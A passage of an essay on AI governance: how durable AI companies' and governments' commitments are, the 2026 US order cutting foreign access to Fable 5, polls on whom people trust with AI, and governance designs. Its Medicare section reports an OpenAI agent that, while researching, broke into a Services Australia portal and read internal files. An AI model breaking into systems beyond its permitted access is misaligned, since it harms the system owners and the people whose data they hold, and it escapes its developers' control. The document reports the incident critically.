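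Anthropic learned that the tests were ambiguous by trying them, and that is a good reason to revise a policy. Competition is a weaker excuse, because Anthropic had rivals in 2023 and could have written an exception for them at the start. An unconditional promise was worth more to recruits and legislators than a conditional one, and the company abandoned it as the sacrifices it required came closer. Kydland and Prescott's argument would predict this even if Anthropic was sincere both times.

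*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi, reports that many outsiders think Anthropic broke its word. One commenter on *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust* had doubted that, even under the old wording, the company would ever pause until its safeguards were good enough. In its defence, Anthropic had always said it would revise the policy, and it announced the change openly before reaching the levels that would have tested the promise.

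Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes to it, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Nobody outside the company has a veto. Anthropic's published version list shows four more revisions by July 8, 2026. One let the trust approve the choice of outside reviewers. Another restricted full risk reports, which all staff with regular clearance had been entitled to see, to a minimum of 200 employees. A third made clear that the company could still pause whenever it saw fit. Anthropic's leaders used that discretion for the delay announced in November, so the delay is evidence of what they wanted then but does not commit them to pausing again.

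### New leaders and new incentives

Sundar Pichai was Google's chief executive both when it made its weapons pledge and when it removed it. Dario Amodei led Anthropic throughout, and Sam Altman led OpenAI except for five days. Their incentives had changed, because by 2025 and 2026 the leading developers were selling to the military, raising enormous sums and releasing models every few months. At OpenAI, the two people who cared most about the computing pledge did leave, but the shortage Leike complained about had begun while they were still there.

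Biden's executive order on AI, by contrast, was revoked because voters elected a president who had campaigned against it. These are only a few cases, but they suggest that we should judge a government's promise by what the next leader could undo alone, and a company's by what its present leader will want when keeping it becomes expensive.

Changed incentives can also revive a commitment. In June 2026, two months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Trump signed his own order on vetting advanced models, though the vetting is voluntary.

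### Leaving treaties and letting them expire

The 2015 deal that limited Iran's nuclear programme was a political commitment, which Obama made without asking the Senate for its consent. During the negotiations, 47 Republican senators wrote to Iran's leaders that the next president could revoke it "with the stroke of a pen". Trump did so in May 2018, although international inspectors had found that Iran was keeping to the limits. A year later Iran began to exceed them.

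America's commitment to the WHO has changed with its president. Trump gave notice to leave in July 2020, Biden cancelled it on his first day in office, and Trump gave notice again on his first day back in 2025. The United States left a year later, in January 2026. When the country joined in 1948, Congress required it to give a year's notice before leaving and to pay that year's dues. The administration gave the notice, but the WHO said the United States still owed money for 2024 and 2025.

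In *Exiting Treaties* (2005), the legal scholar Laurence Helfer counted 1,547 withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004 and 32,021 ratifications, or about one withdrawal for every 21 ratifications. Only 191 of the 5,416 treaties concluded in those years (3.5%) had lost a member.

Those figures suggest that treaties are durable, but an AI treaty could be less so. Many of the treaties Helfer counted deal with technical matters that no politician campaigns against. Older treaties were also more likely to have lost members; 14% of those concluded between 1945 and 1949 had done so. And the United States, whose membership would matter most, has withdrawn support from international agreements or organisations more than 160 times since 1945, or about twice a year, according to the *ExitUS Dataset*.

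Joining a treaty usually takes more agreement than leaving it. The US Senate must approve a treaty by a two-thirds vote, but, as Helfer notes, the executive usually decides alone to withdraw. In 1972 the Senate approved a treaty limiting missile defences by 88 votes to 2, and President George W. Bush withdrew from it in 2002 without asking the Senate. Congress can require the president to get approval before withdrawing. In December 2023 it barred presidents from leaving NATO without either a two-thirds vote of the Senate or a new law, though no president has yet tested this.

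Schmidt finds in *Damaged Relations* that when a state leaves a treaty, the other members ratify fewer agreements with it afterwards. Departures aren't always permanent. The Soviet Union left the WHO in 1949 and returned in the 1950s.

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each. It allowed one extension of up to five years, which the two presidents used in 2021. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, but neither country withdrew, and the treaty expired on February 5, 2026, without a replacement. Veto players make it harder to abandon a treaty while it is in force, but when the treaty reaches its end date, any of them can block a replacement.

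### Durable mistakes

A commitment that is hard to undo can preserve an error. In 1958 Congress banned the use, in any amount, of food additives that caused cancer in animals. Chemists later learned to detect far smaller traces, and the ban then covered substances whose risk was negligible. The courts refused to let regulators make exceptions, and Congress did not exempt pesticide residues until 1996.

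AI changes faster than food chemistry. If the computing needed for a given performance falls tenfold every two years, a model that took 10²⁶ calculations in 2023 would take about 10²⁵ in 2025. A statute that fixed Biden's threshold would have missed the 2025 model, which would be just as dangerous. According to *Veto Players and Policy Trade-Offs*, scholars often see a conflict between being able to keep a good policy and being able to change a bad one. When Anthropic stopped prescribing lists of safeguards for future models, it similarly said the lists had proved too rigid.

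A law can avoid some of this conflict by fixing the duty and letting an agency adjust the details. Congress could require developers to guard dangerous models and let the agency decide each year which models count as dangerous. The agency might be able to tighten the rule just by publishing a reason, but need Congress's consent to loosen it. The Montreal Protocol works a little like this, since two-thirds of its members can speed up the phase-out of a chemical it already covers without each country having to ratify the change. But a rule can also be too strict, and one that is hard to loosen could keep useful medical models restricted for years.

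Helfer points out that states are more willing to join a treaty, and to promise more in it, when it is easy to leave, but they are also more tempted to leave when it becomes inconvenient. Many arms control treaties let a state withdraw if it judges that extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. For an AI treaty, the length of notice could matter more than the grounds for withdrawal. A year's notice would give other states time to respond, but developers would release several generations of models in that time.

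### What it takes to undo each commitment

The table runs roughly from the easiest commitment to undo to the hardest.

| Commitment | Who can undo it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pledge with no schedule or outside check | Managers, by doing nothing | OpenAI's promise of computing power |
| Executive order or political deal | The president | Biden's AI order, the Iran deal |
| Published company policy | Managers, usually with the board | Anthropic's pause condition |
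| Treaty near its end date | Any party whose consent renewal needs | New START |
| Treaty that allows exit | Usually the president, after a period of notice | US membership of the WHO |
| Binding agreement with a public authority | The company and the authority together | OpenAI's 2025 commitments to two attorneys general |
| US statute | Both houses and the president, or two-thirds of both houses | Obama's healthcare law |
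| US constitutional rule | Normally two-thirds of both houses and three-quarters of the states | The limit of two presidential terms |

The White House Accord belongs near the top of the table because it is voluntary. Neighbouring rows could be swapped, since how long a commitment lasts also depends on how soon someone wants to end it. For example, a company's board can approve a new policy in an afternoon, but an executive order may last eight years if the president likes it.

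Legislators can make a company's policy harder to abandon without writing it themselves. California's 2025 AI law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. A developer that makes an important change to its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. If a target were part of the framework, the developer could no longer miss it in silence, as OpenAI did with its computing pledge. But the developer still writes the framework, and it could lawfully remove a promise to pause as long as it explained why.

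## How does the choice look to people outside the controlling country?

President Biden's AI order, Anthropic's promise to pause and California's AI law all affected people far beyond the United States, but those people had no vote on whether they were adopted or ended. About 96% of the world's population lives outside the United States. An outsider is someone who is affected by an AI steward's decisions but is not a citizen of the state that controls it. Outsiders cannot vote that state's government out, and few of them own shares in AI developers. Those who bought Anthropic's shares in November cannot outvote its founders.

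### Affected interests and domination

In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), the philosopher Robert Goodin defended the all-affected principle, which holds that democracy should give a say to everyone whose interests a decision might affect. The principle includes people who only might be affected because nobody knows whom a vote will affect until the voters have chosen. Grant and Keohane's participation model of accountability rests on a similar idea. Goodin accepted that the principle, taken strictly, would give nearly everyone a vote on nearly everything. Where that is impractical, states could limit what they do to outsiders or compensate them for it.

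The main objection is that being affected by a decision does not always entitle a person to a vote on it. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagined a woman with four suitors. Her choice of husband will greatly affect all four men, but they have no right to vote on it. Similarly, a company that withdraws a popular chatbot may disappoint millions of foreigners without wronging them. The case for a vote is more persuasive when a decision puts people in danger. Unlike the suitors, who lose something they never had a right to, hospital patients could die in a cyberattack they did nothing to bring about.

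In *Republicanism* (1997), Philip Pettit argues that one person dominates another if he can interfere in her choices and she has no control over how he does so, even if he never interferes. Pettit's later example is Nora in Henrik Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, whose husband Torvald indulges almost all her wishes. She is still not free, because she depends on his staying indulgent. A country whose hospitals use an American model is in a similar position if the US government can switch the model off at will.

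Critics such as Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer reply that the probability of interference matters more than the power to interfere. Pettit answers that, on that view, Nora could make herself freer just by flattering Torvald. His answer also applies to governments that might praise an American president to keep their access to AI. But a hospital choosing its software has good reason to care whether the chance of losing it is 1% or 50%.

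### Whom people abroad trust

In the first half of 2025, the Pew Research Center asked more than 28,000 adults in 24 countries, as well as a panel of Americans, whether they trusted the European Union, the United States and China to regulate the use of AI effectively. In the median country, 53% trusted the EU, 37% the United States and 27% China (*How People Around the World View AI*, 2025).

Nine of the 25 countries Pew surveyed belong to the EU, which probably raised the EU's figure. Pew did not survey China, and a median gives Greece as much weight as India. The interviews also took place before the events of 2026. People who trust the EU to write rules might trust it less if it owned a leading AI developer.

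*Public Trust in Global AI Governance Across Geopolitical Rivals* (Li, 2026) compares parallel surveys in the United States and China. Respondents in each country trusted their own government most and the rival government least, with the EU, technology firms and research institutes in between. People who thought AI was good for society and supported international cooperation tended to trust all these actors more, including the rival government. Li suggests that emphasising shared benefits might build trust, but the pattern may instead arise because people who are trusting by nature also like AI and cooperation. Some Chinese respondents may also have been reluctant to criticise their government. Because both surveys took place in leading AI powers, they provide little evidence of how people in other countries, such as Kenya or Australia, view either power.

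### Eighteen days without Fable 5

On June 12, 2026, three days after Fable 5's public release, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using it and Mythos 5. The government's letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone's access.

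The Commerce Department had used an "is informed" letter, which lets it tell a single company privately that it needs an export licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds: a 2018 statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation on exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. But the order covered every foreign national, so Anthropic needed a licence to serve even those with no ties to military intelligence.

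The department also treated using a model over the internet as an export, though it had advised companies for years that remote access to software was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to bring remote access under export controls. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user sends a prompt and gets an answer, but never sees the model's weights. The government could reply that a rival can copy some of a model's abilities by training on a huge number of its answers. But under the same rules, giving a foreigner in the United States a program's compiled code is not an export, even though an expert could laboriously reconstruct the source code from it.

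Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considered the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. Legion, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, challenged the order in an American court on June 23. Sawicki (2026), in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, reported that Legion dropped the case after the order ended. The suit therefore did not settle whether the government could issue such an order again.

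The order may have been meant to protect foreigners as well as Americans, since an attacker anywhere could have used Fable 5 against a hospital in Nairobi. S&P Global reported that Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, whose bureau issued the order, said it was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) disputes the danger. When the company repeated the test that had alarmed officials, several weaker models found the same software flaws. Anthropic stood to benefit from that result, and the letter gave people abroad no evidence to judge which side was right.

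The department lifted the controls on June 30, after 18 days. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026). In an announcement, Anthropic promised the US government expanded early access to new models, quick warnings about failed safeguards and computing power for tests, but made no similar promises to other governments.

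Al Carns, a British MP and former armed forces minister, said British hospitals had been trying out the model when a foreign government turned it off. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, warned that a nation dependent on others for its technology can be disconnected overnight. Antena 3's *Politicienii europeni, după blocarea accesului la Anthropic* reports both reactions. The European Commission said such measures must "not be discriminatory against partners", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the cut-off also weakened allies' cyber defences.

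On Pettit's account, foreigners remained dominated even after they regained access to the models, because they still had no control over whether Washington would cut them off again.

### OpenAI's agent in the Medicare portal

A week after the Fable order, an unreleased OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It failed to reach non-public data at one Australian health agency, then broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. It read parts of the portal's internal program files and settings and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records. In November the Australian government released almost 100 pages of emails and messages about the breach, from which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs most of these dates:

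| Date in Australia, 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By August 12 | OpenAI's security team records the breach | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia | 83 |
| September 11 | Staff notice the email | 84 |
| September 15 | Staff confirm the flaw and take the portal offline | 88 |
| September 19 | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |
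| September 24 | The prime minister tells the public | 97 |

OpenAI found the breach while searching through billions of agent runs, which may excuse some of the first 54 days, but the next 29 are harder to excuse. HeadTopics' *Australia to impose criminal penalties on AI companies after Medicare data hack* reports that Sam Altman met Australia's deputy prime minister about a week before the company sent its email. Australian officials then took nine days to tell the prime minister's office.

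On October 6 a parliamentary committee questioned Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, in Sydney. He apologised and said the company had wanted to understand the facts before it told anyone. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reported that he also agreed Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. OpenAI now promises to notify victims even when it knows only part of what happened. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reported Kwon's statement that the company had alerted the state of New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours.

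The committee could question and embarrass OpenAI and make recommendations, but it could not fine the company. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Altman declined to appear. An Australian committee has no practical way to compel a witness who stays in California. Parliament had more success with its own government, which released the emails after a senator asked for them.

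On November 10 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced that AI companies would have to report such incidents and that a new regulator could impose significant penalties. The government plans to introduce the law in 2027, according to CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. The review behind the announcement recommended only that the government "consider" mandatory reporting, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The government published the review's recommendations but not its findings. Albanese called the breach minor, and OpenAI is not expected to face a penalty for it.

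Until the law changes, companies can largely decide whether to tell Australia about such a breach, as both OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged. OpenAI's email was therefore voluntary, and Australians remained dependent on the company's goodwill.

### A foreign firm or a foreign state?

Outsiders can punish a foreign firm more easily than a foreign state. A country can sue the firm, fine it or ban its products. But a government is generally immune from lawsuits in other countries' courts over its official acts, so a Kenyan court could not have overturned the Fable order. International courts depend heavily on states' consent. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had unlawfully mined Nicaragua's harbours and supported rebels there. The United States vetoed a Security Council resolution that called on it to comply, and never paid compensation.

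However, a firm's home government can undo much of this advantage. Anthropic disagreed with the June order but obeyed it the same day. If Kenya had threatened to fine the company for cutting off a hospital, Anthropic would almost certainly still have obeyed the US government, which has power over its offices, its staff and most of its business. An outsider who trusts Anthropic but not the US government is therefore still exposed to that government's decisions. Buying shares in American developers, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom has suggested foreigners should be able to do, would not remove that exposure.

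Nationalisation would leave outsiders dealing with a foreign state alone instead of a state and a firm, but they might lose the ability to sue. A state can, however, sign treaties and accept responsibility for harm. In the 1930s Canada accepted responsibility for a private smelter in British Columbia whose fumes had damaged farms in Washington State. It agreed to arbitration and paid the United States compensation. Outsiders are better protected by a foreign state if it will accept that kind of duty, and otherwise by a firm they can sue in their own courts.

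### What middle powers can do

Middle powers are countries such as Australia, Britain, France and India, which have wealth and influence but much less AI capacity than the United States or China. After the Fable order, many of their politicians and researchers wanted to build more AI at home. Kohli (2026) argued that India should do so in *The AI Kill Switch, And Why Sovereign AI Just Became Non-Negotiable*. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, pointed to a £1.1 billion investment in AI chips, according to am.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026).

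A country's own model would be hard for Washington to switch off, but it may not be good enough to replace an American one. Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen said in The Decoder that France's Mistral had "fallen far behind", and that Europe lacked large data centres and enough power generation. Analysts quoted in Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* said European businesses still put performance ahead of independence. Each new frontier developer would also add a competitor to the AI race. A hospital in Nairobi that switched to a French model would then depend on France.

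Countries could share the cost. The mathematician Gitta Kutyniok wants an "Airbus moment" for AI, a reference to the European aircraft maker that challenged Boeing. Europe's Galileo satellites may be a closer precedent. European governments built them partly because the US military controlled GPS and could restrict its signal. But the project began in earnest in the early 2000s and offered its first services only in 2016. An AI developer would have replaced its models many times in that period. A partner in a joint project can also become an outsider. Britain helped pay for Galileo, then lost access to its encrypted government signal after leaving the EU.

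Market rules cost less, but a firm may leave a country if obeying its rules costs more than it earns there. A developer that makes $300 million a year in one country would do better to leave than to spend $500 million a year on a required reporting and testing system. If ten such countries adopted the same rules and accepted the same system, the developer would make $3 billion a year across them and have good reason to stay. Even then, a ban on sales would not have kept OpenAI's agent out of the Medicare portal, because the agent was not on sale in Australia. A country needs penalties for the harm itself in such cases, and Australia is considering an offence of failing to prevent such harm.

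Open models give users the best protection against being cut off, because a foreign government cannot recall weights that a hospital has already downloaded. But the hospital would still need chips to run the model, and attackers could download the same weights. Countries also can't count on companies to keep publishing their best models, as Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen warned.

Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute doubts that Europe can build competitors to Mythos or Fable. He would secure access through contracts tied to investment in data centres, backed by credible trade threats. A contract with Anthropic alone would not have helped in June, because the company would still have had to obey the order. The US government would have to promise access too, for example by guaranteeing 90 days' notice before it cut off hospitals, except in an emergency that it would have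 to justify to its partners. It has more reason to promise this to the Netherlands, which can use ASML's machines as leverage, than to Kenya. Kenya's best chance may be to join a group of countries that bargains for all its members, so that Kenyan hospitals have time to install another model before the old one stops.

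## Do political beliefs decide whom people want in charge of AI?

Americans disagree about who should control AI. One simple explanation is that people who distrust business want the state to hold dangerous AI, while people who distrust the state want firms to keep it. A stronger hypothesis is that people's views about state and market shape their judgements of AI risk. Someone who dislikes regulation would then find reasons to think AI is safe, because admitting the danger would strengthen the case for regulating it.

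If this hypothesis is right, evidence about how well companies guard their models, or how well inspectors did in Iraq, will change few minds. The hypothesis also predicts that the left and right will differ over how dangerous AI is and who should control it, which surveys can check.

### Cultural cognition and solution aversion

Psychologists and legal scholars have proposed two mechanisms that could produce this effect. In one, which Dan Kahan of Yale Law School called cultural cognition, people tend to accept claims about risk that fit their group's values, because disagreeing with friends usually harms them more than being wrong about science. Kahan contrasted "hierarchical individualists", who respect authority and dislike interference in business, with "egalitarian communitarians", who blame business for inequality and want society to look after its members.

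In *Cultural Cognition of the Risks and Benefits of Nanotechnology* (2009), Kahan and colleagues studied a technology that few Americans knew much about. Half of about 1,850 people read two short paragraphs, one on its possible benefits and one on its possible risks. The other half read nothing. Among people who read nothing, hierarchical individualists and egalitarian communitarians gave similar answers when asked whether the benefits outweighed the risks. Among those who read the paragraphs, hierarchical individualists were much more likely than egalitarian communitarians to think that they did.

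Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay proposed the other mechanism in *Solution Aversion* (2014), arguing that people deny a problem when they dislike the remedy. In one experiment, Americans read a scientific statement about how much global temperatures would rise, together with a proposed solution. Among Republicans, 22% expected a rise at least as large as the statement predicted when the solution was government regulation, such as a carbon tax, and 55% did when it was green technology from the free market. The solution made no difference to Democrats' answers. But the left can do this too. In another experiment, supporters of gun control played down the number of violent break-ins when the proposed remedy was looser gun laws.

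If solution aversion applies to AI, a free-market conservative will take the risk of catastrophe more seriously if he hears that private insurers could deal with it. But neither experiment was about AI, and both recorded what people said just after reading a short text.

### A choice between proposals in seven countries

For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in December 2025 across Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. They used a conjoint experiment, which asks people to choose between packages instead of rating one idea at a time. Each person saw nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, three each for the workplace, policing and warfare.

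A computer randomly set three features of each proposal: whether it aimed at people's safety or at innovation, whether governments or technology firms would develop it, and whether it applied nationally or internationally. Because the features varied at random, the difference between how often people chose safety proposals and how often they chose innovation proposals measures how much the aim mattered to them.

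That difference was 12 percentage points, so people chose safety proposals about 56% of the time and innovation proposals about 44%. These figures understate the preference, because both proposals had the same aim in about 43% of pairs. Where the aims differed, the safety proposal must have won about 60% of the time. The preferences for governments over firms and for international over national rules were only about a quarter as large. By the same calculation, each of those options won about 53% of the time when the two proposals differed on that point.

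The countries agreed more about safety than about who should provide it:

| Country | Safety or innovation? | Governments or firms? | National or international? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Safety | Firms, slightly | International |
| China | No clear preference | Governments | National |
| Germany | Safety | Governments | International |
| India | Safety, weakly | No clear preference | International |
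| South Africa | Safety | No clear preference | International |
| United Kingdom | Safety | Governments | International |
| United States | Safety | Governments | No clear preference |

The two leading AI powers were the only countries where people did not prefer international rules. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest this is because people there have a national advantage to protect. Preferences also varied with how AI was used. People favoured governments for policing and warfare but had no clear preference about who should be in charge of AI in the workplace, and they wanted international rules most for warfare.

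### Left and right, national and international

Lundgren and Tallberg measured ideology with three questions about income equality, public or private ownership, and the government's responsibility for people. These topics are close to the views on state and market in the hypothesis. Before the survey, they publicly registered a prediction that the left would prefer government rules more strongly than the right. The difference was modest, so they found "only limited support" for the prediction. Ideology did not predict overall support for regulating AI.

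The result also counts against the idea that ideology decides how people see the risk. People who thought AI was riskier more strongly preferred safety over innovation. If ideology largely determined their view of the risk, left and right should have differed in that preference too, but they hardly did.

Political beliefs could still matter. Left and right mean different things in Germany and China, so pooling seven countries may hide a divide within one of them. Every proposal was also a form of regulation, so strict libertarians had no option that suited them. The firms in the experiment would only write rules, and someone who would let firms write rules for AI at work might still want the army to guard a model that could help make a biological weapon.

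Views on international cooperation did matter. People who wanted their country to work with others on global problems, even at some cost to its sovereignty, preferred international rules for AI, while people who disagreed had almost no preference. This is not very surprising, since the two questions are so alike, but it suggests that people apply their existing views of other countries to AI. Pew Research Center's *Do people trust China, the U.S. or the EU to regulate AI?* similarly links trust in a foreign regulator to overall opinion of that power.

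Trust in particular institutions also predicted people's preferences better than ideology did. People with more confidence in their government preferred government rules more strongly. Those with more confidence in technology companies preferred them less strongly, though even they leaned slightly towards governments. Lundgren and Tallberg had not planned these comparisons in advance, and the survey can't show whether the trust came before the preference.

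### "None of the above"

RAND, an American research institute, asked a question much closer to stewardship. Its survey of 2,000 US adults in March and April 2025 asked whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026, *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*). Respondents could pick the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, "no oversight necessary" or "none of the above".

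"None of the above" was the most common answer. Among people who named a steward, more than half chose one of the two partnerships, while private firms and the US government each had moderate support. Many of those who wanted shared control also thought it very important for the United States to lead the world in AI.

People who answer "none of the above" when asked whom they trust may distrust every candidate, though Sargent and colleagues treat the answer as having no opinion. In their regression, people who chose "none of the above" cared about monitoring AI roughly as much as those who chose a public-private partnership, and more than those who chose private firms. This is some evidence of distrust, since people with no interest in the subject would be expected to care less.

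On the other hand, women and people with lower incomes were less likely to choose a partnership over "none of the above", and some of them may have been unsure what such a partnership would be. Women may also be warier of AI. In Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026), 12% of women felt very positive about it, compared with 25% of men. A separate "don't know" option would have helped distinguish people who were unsure from those who were distrustful.

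The regression did not include party or left-right ideology, so it cannot test the main hypothesis, but it does link other beliefs to the choice of steward. Each extra point of concern about Chinese leadership in AI, on a ten-point scale, was associated with about 14% higher odds of choosing the US government over "none of the above", and about 11% higher odds of choosing private firms. Each extra point in the importance respondents gave to monitoring was associated with about 23% higher odds of choosing a multinational partnership.

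### American opinion in September and October 2026

Later polls support the view that many Americans distrust everyone who might be put in charge of AI. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, published on September 30, 2026, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In October, an Associated Press-NORC poll found that about four in ten trusted neither party on AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. Only about half of Democrats and half of Republicans thought their own party was better equipped to handle it.

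Americans don't much trust their government to regulate AI either. In spring 2025, the polling company Ipsos asked people in 30 countries whether they trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), 54% did on average, with 81% in Singapore and 31% in the United States, the lowest of all. Americans in the conjoint experiment still preferred government rules to those of technology firms, which is consistent with distrusting both but distrusting firms more.

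Support for AI rules crosses party lines. Quinnipiac found that 86% of respondents would make AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* found that majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a September poll, reports that people wanted companies and the government to manage AI together, and that their views did not closely follow party.

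The best evidence for a political divide concerns the speed of AI development. In the October poll, about three-quarters of Democrats thought AI was developing too fast, compared with about half of Republicans. Solution aversion could explain this, since slowing AI down would probably require regulation. But President Trump had spent September rejecting any slowdown, so some Republicans may have been following their party's leader rather than their views about markets, though about half of all Republicans still disagreed with him.

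### How the question changes the ranking

Whom people trust more with AI can depend on the job a poll asks about. When Morning Consult asked whom Americans trusted to use AI responsibly, AI companies did better than the federal government, though more people distrusted the companies than trusted them. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) reported in June, during the dispute over Fable 5, that when people were asked whom they trusted more to judge whether a model was safe, twice as many picked the government as picked AI companies. Both results could be right, since using AI well and testing it for danger are different skills.

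Answers also depend on which candidates a survey lists. In 2018 Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, then at Oxford, asked 2,000 Americans about many possible developers of AI. Campus Technology's *Who Do We Trust to Develop and Manage AI?* (2019) reported that university researchers came first with 50% and the US military second with 49%. The federal government ranked well below the military. RAND's list included neither universities nor the military, so some people who chose "none of the above" may have wanted one of them. Others may have wanted independent experts. Fathom's *Rising AI Use, Rising Calls for Action* (2025) found that Americans of both parties trusted such experts to set limits on AI.

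Pollsters sometimes compare answers to different questions. Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* concludes that people are more likely to trust governments than business on AI. Its evidence is that 54% trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, while 48% trusted that their data would be safe with companies that use AI.

People also seem to want AI regulation more when it is described as "safety" than as "protecting industries." In *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, Vigers and Lall report that 80% of Americans would keep rules for safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% would put speed first. But when Ipsos and Google asked people around the world to choose between advances in fields such as medicine and protecting industries through regulation, 58% chose the advances and 41% the regulation.

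Forced-choice questions show people's priorities more clearly. In Fathom's *AI Governance*, Americans preferred international coordination on very advanced AI to full US control by only 49% to 41%. They preferred shared decision-making to leaving decisions to companies by 53% to 35%. Anyone who cites a poll to support one steward should therefore say what job the pollsters described and what alternatives they offered.

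### Are experts and activists more ideological?

Most people have no worked-out ideology to apply to AI. Philip Converse found in interviews from 1956 that only about 12% of Americans judged politics even roughly in terms of left and right. Activists and policy analysts are much more likely to do so. Kahan also found that Americans who knew more science were more divided over climate change, since greater knowledge went with more worry among egalitarians and less among individualists. Experts could therefore be better at finding arguments for the steward they already prefer.

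There is less direct evidence about AI. Thierer's case against state ownership is what one would expect from a free-market think tank, though he accepts some regulation. The fight between industry groups in the 2026 elections is harder to explain by ideology, since both groups drew on technology fortunes. The Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future* attributes one split among its experts to different forecasts of whether frontier AI will stay expensive and concentrated or become cheap and widespread. That would be a disagreement about facts, unless ideology also affects which forecast an expert finds convincing.

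Profession and social position matter too. In 2019 Zhang, Dafoe and colleagues surveyed 524 AI researchers, who placed high trust in international and scientific organisations but little in national militaries, which the American public had ranked near the top. In the conjoint experiment, well-paid, highly educated professionals preferred governments over firms by about 9 points more than people with none of those advantages did, and their preference for safety was about 9 points smaller.

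A survey that asked experts, activists and the public the same questions about ideology, risk and stewards at the same time would better test whether ideology predicts experts' answers more strongly than other people's. Lundgren and Tallberg's data already allow a rough test, because about 3,300 of their respondents answered all three factual questions about AI correctly. Researchers could check whether left-wing and right-wing respondents differ more in that group than among the rest.

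Even a strong link would not prove that ideology came first, because free-market think tanks tend to hire people who already doubt the need for regulation. Researchers could follow people for several years to see whether those who change their minds about the risk also change their preferred steward. They could also adapt Campbell and Kay's experiment by telling some experts that the remedy for AI risk is a government licence and others that it is private insurance, then asking both groups how likely a catastrophe is without either. If free-market experts gave a higher probability when told the remedy was insurance, their dislike of regulation would be affecting their judgement of the danger.

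## Which governance design follows from which judgement of trust?

A governance design divides the powers to build, secure, share and oversee AI among several parties, so it determines whom people must trust, and to do what.

| Design | Who holds the system | Who must be trusted, and for what | Failure it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| National project | The state, perhaps through contractors | Political leaders, not to misuse it | Abuse by the government |
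| Partial public ownership | A firm | The firm, to be safe, and the state, to regulate a firm it partly owns | Accidents at the firm |
| Private firms under law and audit | Firms | Regulators and auditors, to find and punish faults | Accidents before release |
| International inspection | Firms or states | States, to admit inspectors and act on their reports | Secret projects |
| Joint international project | The project's members | The host country, not to seize it | Rivals that stay outside |
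| Open global investment | Firms with shareholders worldwide | The host government, to regulate well and respect foreign owners | Harm to people who own no shares |
| International ban | Nobody, for systems above the limit | States, to find and stop violators | Systems below the limit, and secret projects |

### A national project

Aschenbrenner's case for state control rests mainly on security and command. In *Situational Awareness* he argues that no start-up could protect superintelligence (AI much smarter than people) from Chinese spies, and that no chief executive should command what may be the world's most powerful weapon. He expected the American government to have a project under way by 2027 or 2028. Developers and cloud providers could form a joint venture under a defence contract, much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin work for the Pentagon, so the government would not have to seize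 them. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) describes a possible legal route to centralizing the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do. Under the Defense Production Act, the US president can make companies accept defence contracts and can control the distribution of essential supplies. If the government took most of the advanced computing power for its own project, other developers might be unable to train frontier models, even if they remained private.

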